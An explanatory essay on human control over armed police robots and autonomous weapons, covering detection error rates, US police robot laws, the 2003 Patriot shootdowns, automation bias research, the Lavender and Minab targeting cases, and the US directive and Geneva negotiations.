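The policing standard for using force is stricter than the one in war, and it applies to rubber bullets as well as real ones. Police must therefore meet it when they use a robot with tear gas or rubber bullets, even though such a robot is less likely to kill than one with a rifle and may seem a sensible place to start delegating. Nobody in a crowd is a lawful target because of their status alone. A man who is about to throw a bottle at someone's head may be a lawful target for a few seconds and stop being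 one when he puts the bottle down and walks away.

Most crowds also contain far more peaceful people than violent ones, which makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose a robot watches a crowd of 1,000 people, 5 of whom are violent, and its software flags 90% of violent people and 1% of peaceful ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 violent people (0.9 × 5) and about 10 peaceful ones (0.01 × 995). If the robot fired a rubber bullet at everyone it flagged, more than two-thirds of its targets would be peaceful.

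The same software's flags would be right much more often in a riot. If 100 of the 1,000 people were violent, it would flag 90 of them and 9 peaceful people, so about 91% of its flags would be right. A manufacturer could honestly advertise that figure after testing the robot in a staged riot, and a city could then use the robot at a march where most of its flags would be wrong. For 95% of its flags to be right in the mostly peaceful crowd, the software could wrongly flag only about one peaceful person in 4,200.

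A robot would flag more peaceful people over a whole demonstration than in a single check. If it checked everyone again each minute for an hour, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 450 peaceful people at least once. Real mistakes would not be independent, since the same woman with a rolled-up umbrella might set it off repeatedly, so the true number would fall between the figure for a single check and 450.

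Better detection would help less with tear gas, because gas spreads. Even if the robot correctly identified all 5 violent people, a canister dropped among them would also affect people nearby. Someone would have to decide whether stopping 5 people justifies gassing 50, which is close to the proportionality judgement that Arkin's governor based on a table of made-up numbers.

The low risk of death also makes people more willing to approve such robots and to use them often. According to Police Magazine, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on armed robots in 2024, he wrote that police already used remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded people. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their decision on killing by robot within a week, but their ban did not cover tear gas or Tasers.

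### Turning police rules into software

Peter Asaro, who had argued that the laws of war require human judgement, took up policing in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), a paper for researchers in human-robot interaction. He wrote that they can try to design encounters in which a robot might use violence, or they can rule such encounters out, a choice he called the "deadly design problem". He thought engineers might well get a robot to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but that many other parts of the law on police force would be much harder to implement.

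Arkin's notation shows where the difficulty lies. A programmer could write the usual condition for shooting someone roughly as follows:

ThreatToLife AND ThreatIsImminent AND NoMilderMeansWouldWork

Software can check that line as easily as it checked whether a target was near a cemetery, but nothing can supply these values in advance the way a map can mark a cemetery. Whether a threat is imminent depends on what a person will do next. Whether milder means would work depends on how the person would react to something nobody has tried yet, such as a few more minutes of talking. American courts also ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have used the force, and they have never defined "reasonable" as a number a programmer could use.

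A distressed man holding a kitchen knife in a car park might not answer when a robot tells him to drop it. He may be about to attack someone, but he may also be deaf, or too frightened of the robot to move. An officer might put away her gun, step back and ask his name. A robot could follow a script for this too, but it would have to detect that the script was needed, and the man might not respond to a machine as he would to an officer.

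Officers often justify a shooting by saying they feared for their lives, but a robot has no life to lose. Jenkins thought that if the man threatened only the robot, the case for lethal force would be much weaker or disappear. He still saw a good argument for force when someone threatens a hostage, because the danger to the hostage is the same whether police send an officer or a robot.

Asaro asked researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force on people, and to consider codes and laws against such robots. His moratorium was broader than Arkin's because it covered research. Like the earlier appeals to engineers, it was voluntary.

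### The case for police robots with weapons

Supporters argue mainly that distance gives police time. According to Wessling, some supporters in San Francisco said that officers often use deadly force because they feel their lives are in danger, so a robot could reduce the number of people police kill. An officer watching a man with a knife through a camera does not need to decide within a second whether to shoot him. The robot might also get close enough to use a Taser or pepper spray, while an officer at a safe distance could use only a gun.

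As with Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, the advantage comes from distance, which is a reason for remote control but not for delegation. A robot that decides for itself can act faster and needs fewer operators, but speed rarely helps in police work because the law usually favours waiting if nobody is in immediate danger.

A gunman in a school is an exception, because people may die during any delay. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones designed to distract school shooters, crash into them or spray them with irritants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the company's online demonstrations used stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman might fire at the drone and hit children running away behind it. Axon, formerly Taser International, had paused a plan for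 Taser-carrying drones in schools after a public outcry. The drones were based on much the same idea as the firm's 2007 robot.

The Dallas case shows the limits of the argument that robots give police more time. The robot kept officers out of danger, but Brown used it to end the standoff rather than prolong it. He may have been right, since Johnson had already killed five people. But police can use the distance a robot gives them either to wait or to attack without risk to themselves.

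### The case against, and a proposed moratorium

Opponents expect police to use force more often if robots can deliver it. Patrick Lin, co-author of the report for the US Navy, made this argument about police in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year*, though he accepted that robots can save officers' lives. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants to ban robots from using any force on people, even pushing or nudging, as Stanley (2022) explained in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*. Stanley worried that a weak or hacked radio signal could direct force at the wrong target. He also argued that rare emergencies are a poor basis for policy, because police use force far more often in ordinary encounters, much of it without justification.

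Stanley's evidence is about police in general. American police kill around a thousand people a year, Black people are three times as likely as white people to be among them, and over 98% of police shootings since 2013 had not led to criminal charges. In San Francisco, the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports, Black people were 9.7 times as likely as white people to be killed by police between 2013 and 2021. These numbers are a reason to doubt that anyone would hold police to account for misusing a robot, but they do not show that robots would increase the violence. Being at a safe distance could make officers calmer or more careless, and the one killing in Dallas is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

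The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, used this uncertainty as an argument for a moratorium. Policing Project's *Police Robots* covers drones as well as ground robots, and the proposed rules would forbid police to:

- put a weapon on a robot for use against a person
- use a robot in a way that is reasonably likely to kill or injure someone
- use a robot to threaten someone physically

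Another rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except to protect them during a search and rescue or keep them away from a hazard. So police could not park a row of robots across a street to hold back a march, even if the robots were unarmed.

The Policing Project argued that the moratorium should cover less-lethal as well as lethal force because American police lack effective oversight and have legal protection from liability for wrongdoing, and because researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. A task force with members from the affected communities could study the products on the market, set criteria for safety and accuracy, and propose changes in the law, including an end to immunity when police recklessly or negligently injure someone with a robot.

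This moratorium would cover remote-controlled robots too, so it is much stricter than the 2019 plan for weapons of war. Its condition for ending is also more demanding. Arkin wanted to know whether robots did as well as soldiers, but the Policing Project also wanted to know whether police departments were fit to use them, which cannot be fixed with better sensors.

### What the United Nations has recommended

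In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, asked for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. His 2014 report to the General Assembly urged states to consider autonomous weapons in law enforcement as well as in war, and less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the UN investigator on freedom of assembly, published joint recommendations on how police should manage demonstrations. They said states should prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution.

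Heyns then led the drafting of a 2020 text by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. According to the text, police must never use fully autonomous weapons at assemblies. Courts give weight to the committee's interpretations, but these do not bind states as the treaty does.

The committee did not forbid remote-controlled tear gas, but treated gas as a last resort because it affects everyone in an area. It said police should warn people and give them enough time to leave before using it. If Gazeta Shqip's report from Tirana is right, the police ignored this advice. A person was probably controlling the drone, but the advice still applied.

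The UN human rights office also published guidance on less-lethal weapons in 2020. It advises police to fire rubber bullets and similar projectiles only at violent individuals who pose an imminent threat of injury, and generally to aim at the legs or lower abdomen. It warns that firing from the air or from a height makes hits to the head more likely. This is a strong objection to putting such weapons on drones, and it applies equally to human pilots and software.

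### The law in 2025 and 2026

In the United States the rules depend on the state, the city and sometimes the type of robot. By the end of 2017 at least eight states did not let their police arm drones, according to The Verge Today: Florida, Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written for EFF at the end of November, is therefore too sweeping in saying that no laws protected residents from armed police drones and robots. But a law about drones would not have covered the wheeled robot in Dallas, and North Dakota's 2015 law forbids only lethal weapons on police drones, so it does not rule out Tasers or tear gas.

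In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have prohibited anyone in California, including the police, from making, selling or operating a robot with a weapon on it, as *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots* (2024) reports. He supported limits on armed robots in general but wanted police to keep the option of using them. California's cities therefore still decide for themselves under the 2021 law on military equipment, and some have added to it. A letter from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025) describes a stricter local ordinance that gives the board oversight of how police use the equipment.

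Several newer bills restrict civilians but not police. A New York bill of January 2025 would ban robots and drones with mounted guns, stun guns or chemical agents, whether a person or software controls them, but Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* notes that the bill exempts law enforcement and the military. Illinois General Assembly's *HB5275*, introduced in February 2026, would forbid private drone operators to carry lethal or non-lethal weapons. These bills address a real danger from criminals, but they would not have restricted the police in Dallas or San Francisco.

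Bills that would restrict the police have made less progress. In 2021 two New York City council members proposed to stop the city's police from using or threatening to use armed robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the proposal as a model for other governments. It was only fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. In 2022, however, San Francisco became the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, according to EFF. The New York State Senate listed *Senate Bill S3049*, a 2025–2026 bill to prohibit police from using robots, as still in committee. A Massachusetts bill would ban robots with mounted weapons and stop police from using robots to threaten or restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*.

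Where no law applies, much depends on the manufacturers. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to support weaponising their products. But in 2026 Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of drones to American police, said it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to forbid such uses. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF inferred that Skydio would not restrict its police customers either.

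Almost all of these disputes have been about robots that a person controls. Police robots already vary in how much they can do without human intervention, as *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) points out, but there is no known case of a police robot deciding by itself to use force on someone. The rules do not yet address that possibility. The Oakland Police Department's robot policy, *DGO I 26*, applies only to machines "directly controlled by humans". A footnote excludes autonomous and partially autonomous robots, so the policy neither permits nor forbids officers to let a robot decide to use force.

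## 2003 to 2026: how much control human supervisors have had in practice

Most proposals for limiting armed robots, in war as in policing, depend on a person who approves each use of force or can stop it. Armies have put people in charge of highly automated weapons for decades, and much of the best evidence of how well this works comes from two accidents in the Iraq war in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

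The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for much of his career, explains its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

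Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft it could mistake for missiles, and the army at first advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to work through each step.

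Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot system's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They electronically queried the aircraft's identity and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing.

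The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and little information beyond the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of who was flying where. If they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the symbol had been right, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

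Commanders then added a check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

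The officer could have prevented the shot but never decided to fire. An army board still recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, and Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. The case was a real example of a worry Sparrow published four years later, that officers would be punished for what a machine does.

The official inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they misclassified one in every million observations, two million observations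 would produce two mistakes on average. A police robot in a mostly peaceful crowd has the same problem, because it observes so many harmless people that even a low error rate can produce mistakes.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. More control would not prevent every mistake, since in a third incident the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

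It remains unclear how far the decision to fire on the Tornado was a human one. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley blamed both shootdowns on the army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew may have approved the shot or merely failed to stop it. The difference may not have mattered much, because they had a minute to decide and no other information.

### Automation bias

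Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough reason. It can make people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley argued that the army had made its Patriot crews prone to this bias. Tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but little of this reached the operators. Crews practised routines more than judgement. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that officers had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

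Laboratory experiments have produced similar behaviour. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, describes two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Alan Wagner, who had worked on Arkin's responsibility advisor, was one of the researchers. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial pictures, each marked enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

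When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers. It can be reasonable to accept a second opinion about something glimpsed for a moment, and deferring to the robot would have helped if it had been right 90% of the time. But the participants could not tell that its advice was worthless, and a real operator might not notice either when a system fails in an unfamiliar situation.

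*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a new weapon might therefore make operators trust it too much, though the experiment did not test training.

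These results are compatible with the 2022 survey in which most Americans preferred a piloted drone to an autonomous one, because people can object to letting a machine decide and still follow its advice when they make the decision themselves.

### Ukraine: finishing an attack without the link

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that operators use to fly drones. One solution is to let the operator pick a target on the video screen and have software steer the drone to it if the signal fails. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled test, but they explain why armies want the technology.

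In this arrangement a person chooses the target, usually from live video, and can call off the attack until the link breaks. If the link breaks when the drone is 500 metres from a lorry and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it will hit the lorry 18 seconds later. If the driver jumps out and raises his hands in that time, nobody can call the drone back. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, so this delegates fairly little authority as long as the software stays on the lorry. But if smoke hides the lorry and the software locks on to an ambulance behind it, the drone will attack something that no person chose.

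After its drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some had lost their signal and used AI to complete their missions along planned routes. This is the attacker's own account. The targets were parked military aircraft, which are easier to identify than people. Evidence that drones have selected targets themselves is weaker. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without an operator, but this rests on the company's word.

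Operators kept control of ground robots in a well-known attack near Kharkiv. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had sent a robot loaded with explosives to a Russian position, where it blew up. As a second robot approached, the surviving soldiers raised a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held the robot back, and a drone guided the soldiers to Ukrainian lines. These details come from the brigade, which had reasons to publicise a success. If they are accurate, human control saved several lives because the operators could see the sign and still stop the attack.

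### Gaza: twenty seconds for each name

The best-known report of very short human checks is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* about Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack.

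The check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. It could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant. One officer said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

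The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Outsiders cannot check how long officers spent on each name or how many names they rejected, so the 20-second average is a serious but unconfirmed allegation.

If the officers are right, they could formally have refused but had neither the time nor the information to find a reason. The software did not impose that limit. By their account, commanders decided how certain the system had to be before a name went on the list, and how many civilians an attack on a low-ranking militant was allowed to kill. Under Arkin's governor, people would also have made both choices.

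### Minab: a school on the target list

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is targeting software, not a robot. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and can suggest targets and weapons. People still approve the attacks. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets in the 2026 war on Iran.

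On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US databases listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. A wall had separated the school from the base since about 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

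The first press accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the site would normally have been on a list that analysts built over years and military lawyers examined. Reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the attack, but would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images.

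A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to the software. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records. The school's outdated record went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

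Palantir denied that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This statement and the officials' account could both be true, because users can rely on software to do something that its maker never promised. After the attack, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That suggests a useful check had been missing, but it is not an admission of fault.

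Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior officers bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for warnings while their superiors overrode existing ones. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

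Unlike the Patriot crew, who had a minute before the missile would arrive, the people who approved this attack could have left the school off the first day's list, since it was not going to move. But the government wanted an overwhelming start to the war, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the administration ended the programme they belonged to. The programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

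The attack, the outdated record and the school's public presence are well documented. The claims about over-reliance and ignored warnings come from anonymous officials, and by September the Pentagon had not released its findings. That month, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, which they called more than negligence.

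It is hard to say whether the attack would have happened without Maven. The false record was older than the war, and a planner with a paper list could have picked the same building. But an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues against separating "human error" from systems that shape how people process intelligence. Maven probably mattered most by letting planners prepare so many targets so quickly. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced the system earlier in Somalia, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm, although the timing does not prove that Maven caused the rise.

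### When a human check changes the outcome

A reviewer needs information that the machine did not supply. Suppose a system suggests 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 20, and a second reviewer who independently catches 80% of those leaves 4. But if both read the same outdated record, the second will usually miss whatever the first missed. Minab had several layers of review. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary that refers to the school's place on lists of "verified targets". One reviewer with a recent photograph would have helped more than another layer of review.

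Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones might well have spotted the playground. Such software would help less if people stopped checking for themselves because they assumed it had already done so, as some Maven users reportedly did.

Reviewers also need time, which depends as much on the number of cases as on the deadline for each. If an army doubles its targets without adding staff, it halves the time for each check. Overwork does the most harm when the system fires unless someone objects, because attacks that no reviewer has checked then go ahead.

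The F-18 shootdown also shows that supervisors have to know what the machine will do next. The officer's order would have been sensible with the battery in semi-automatic mode, but it was in automatic mode, and the order proved fatal. Operators can learn this, and the army has since included similar incidents in Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not become much longer, and in tests of three successive versions of the software, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

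Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, and commanders must accept the consequences. Officers who would be punished for delaying fire do not really have a veto. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile could have landed before permission came, and the rule did no harm partly because Iraq fired no more of them at targets the batteries were protecting.

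For about 20 years, the US military had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot without clearly defining the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

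## 2012 to 2026: military rules on human control, from national directives to the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense set out a fuller rule in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who later co-wrote the 2019 plan for a moratorium, led the group that drafted the directive. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this rule when it revised the directive in January 2023.

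### What the American directive requires

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the United States explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Judgement also does not have to mean approving each shot. A captain who switches on a ship's defensive gun as missiles approach has judged that force is necessary, even though the gun then selects its own targets. The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop for every weapon.

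The US Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. They check whether the design allows for human judgement, whether testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, and whether lawyers have found it lawful. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

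Some weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, on the same condition
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

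The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions resemble John Canning's rule that machines should target machines, but they affect only how much review a weapon needs. A sentry robot that selected people as targets by itself would need senior review, and officials could approve it. The second exemption probably covers a Patriot battery guarding a base, so the Pentagon gives its lightest review to the kind of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Such a battery must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing.

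The directive prohibits no type of weapon outright. It is an internal policy that the department can change without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in December 2023 requires it to report any change within 30 days. The 2023 text was still current in February 2026, when a Pentagon contract with OpenAI cited it by date. By then, however, the department's attitude to its suppliers had changed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, it told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI, which soon led to a dispute over autonomous weapons.

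### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The group Article 36 proposed the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the article of the 1977 protocol that requires states to review new weapons. It argued that hardly anyone wanted weapons with no human control, so governments could stop arguing about how to define autonomy and discuss how much control was enough. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person merely presses a button when a light comes on.

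Article 36 later listed what meaningful human control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and be able to judge and act in time. Someone must be accountable for the result. By this test, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did not have meaningful control. If their account is right, the Israeli officers who checked Lavender's names did not have it either, even though a person approved every attack.

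The United States objected to the word "control" more than to "meaningful". A soldier cannot steer or recall an artillery shell, yet armies have long used shells lawfully. More manual control can also make a weapon less accurate, since a self-guided missile may hit a moving tank that a manually steered one would miss. In the 2018 paper, the American delegation argued that the real aim was for machines to do what commanders and operators intended.

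That point about accuracy is fair, but it leaves open how specific the intention has to be. An order to destroy any tank in a valley before Friday also expresses an intention, and it could meet a requirement for "appropriate" judgement. Most versions of meaningful human control would rule it out, or at least require a shorter deadline and a smaller area.

### From informal talks to a draft text

Countries discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols cover weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners hoped for a sixth on autonomous weapons. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any agreement, as WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) explains.

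The first meetings, in 2014, were informal. In 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* outlines the group's history. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that people should not describe these technologies as if they were human. Gianmarco Veruggio made the same complaint about words like "intelligence". The principles are not binding and don't define how much human control a weapon needs.

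The talks then stalled. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Switzerland (2021) spoke for 16 countries, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, and said the experts' failure to go further had "disappointed us deeply". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described the conference's decisions as missed opportunities.

Many governments had meanwhile moved towards a "two-tier approach", a compromise between a total ban and no new rules. Under it, a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, a campaign text, lists this approach among the points where states had found common ground.

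Governments still disagreed about which weapons to prohibit. In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to attack people, and to set binding limits on all others. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its users can't foresee what its force will do. Under the ICRC's plan, militaries could keep a gun that shoots down missiles, with restrictions, but a robot sentry that fires on people by itself would be illegal however accurate it was.

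In 2023 the members told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so countries that opposed a treaty could still help draft a text that might become one. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and kept revising a "rolling text" over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

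### What the draft of December 2025 would have required

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records a version of the usual definition, in which a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users employ it only to injure people or damage objects. Despite the word "lethal," the definition can therefore cover some weapons that normally do not kill.

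The draft prohibits using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require. States would also refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply. Existing law already forbids most of what these prohibitions cover. The draft does not prohibit a weapon simply because it targets people.

The key sentence on human control states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law, including distinction and proportionality. This wording combined the American preference for "judgement" with the campaigners' preference for "control", and "context-appropriate" accommodated both.

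A list of measures then gives the phrase some content. Under these, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning, without human intervention
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
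- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, and steps to reduce automation bias. Most of the ideas are from the 2000s, though the drafters did not credit anyone.

| Proposal from the 2000s | US directive of 2023 | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every shot | Not required | Not required |
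| Machines target only machines | Supervised defences against objects skip the senior review | States should use the weapons only against military objects |
| Limits on place, time and type of target | The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended | States should limit all three, and the number of attacks |
| No learning that changes the rules during a mission | No general ban | States should prevent significant changes without a human |
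| Tests before deployment | Required | States should carry them out |
| A ban or moratorium on all autonomous weapons | None | None |

Neither text adopted the simplest proposal, that a human approve each shot. The draft relied most on the limits on place, time and target that Lin and his colleagues had discussed in 2008. Because the draft used "should" for these measures, a government could accept the whole text and still ignore some of them.

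If a country wanted to put a sentry robot in automatic mode on the strip of land where the farmer sometimes walks, it should fence off the area, set hours for automatic fire, cap the number of attacks and keep a way to shut the robot down. Nobody would have to look at the farmer before the robot fired. The last measure on the list might rule out the sentry altogether, since a person is not an object, but it is only a recommendation. In an August 2026 working paper, ICRC (2026) recommended adding a clear prohibition on targeting people and restricting attacks to things that are military by nature. The second change would allow an attack on a tank, but not on a farmhouse that had become a military target only because soldiers were using it.

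### "Control and human judgement"

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). It was the first time the group had agreed on a full set of elements, and several passages had changed before the report was adopted.

One change was to the key phrase, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Read strictly, "human" now describes only the judgement, so someone could argue that software may supply the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new version because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

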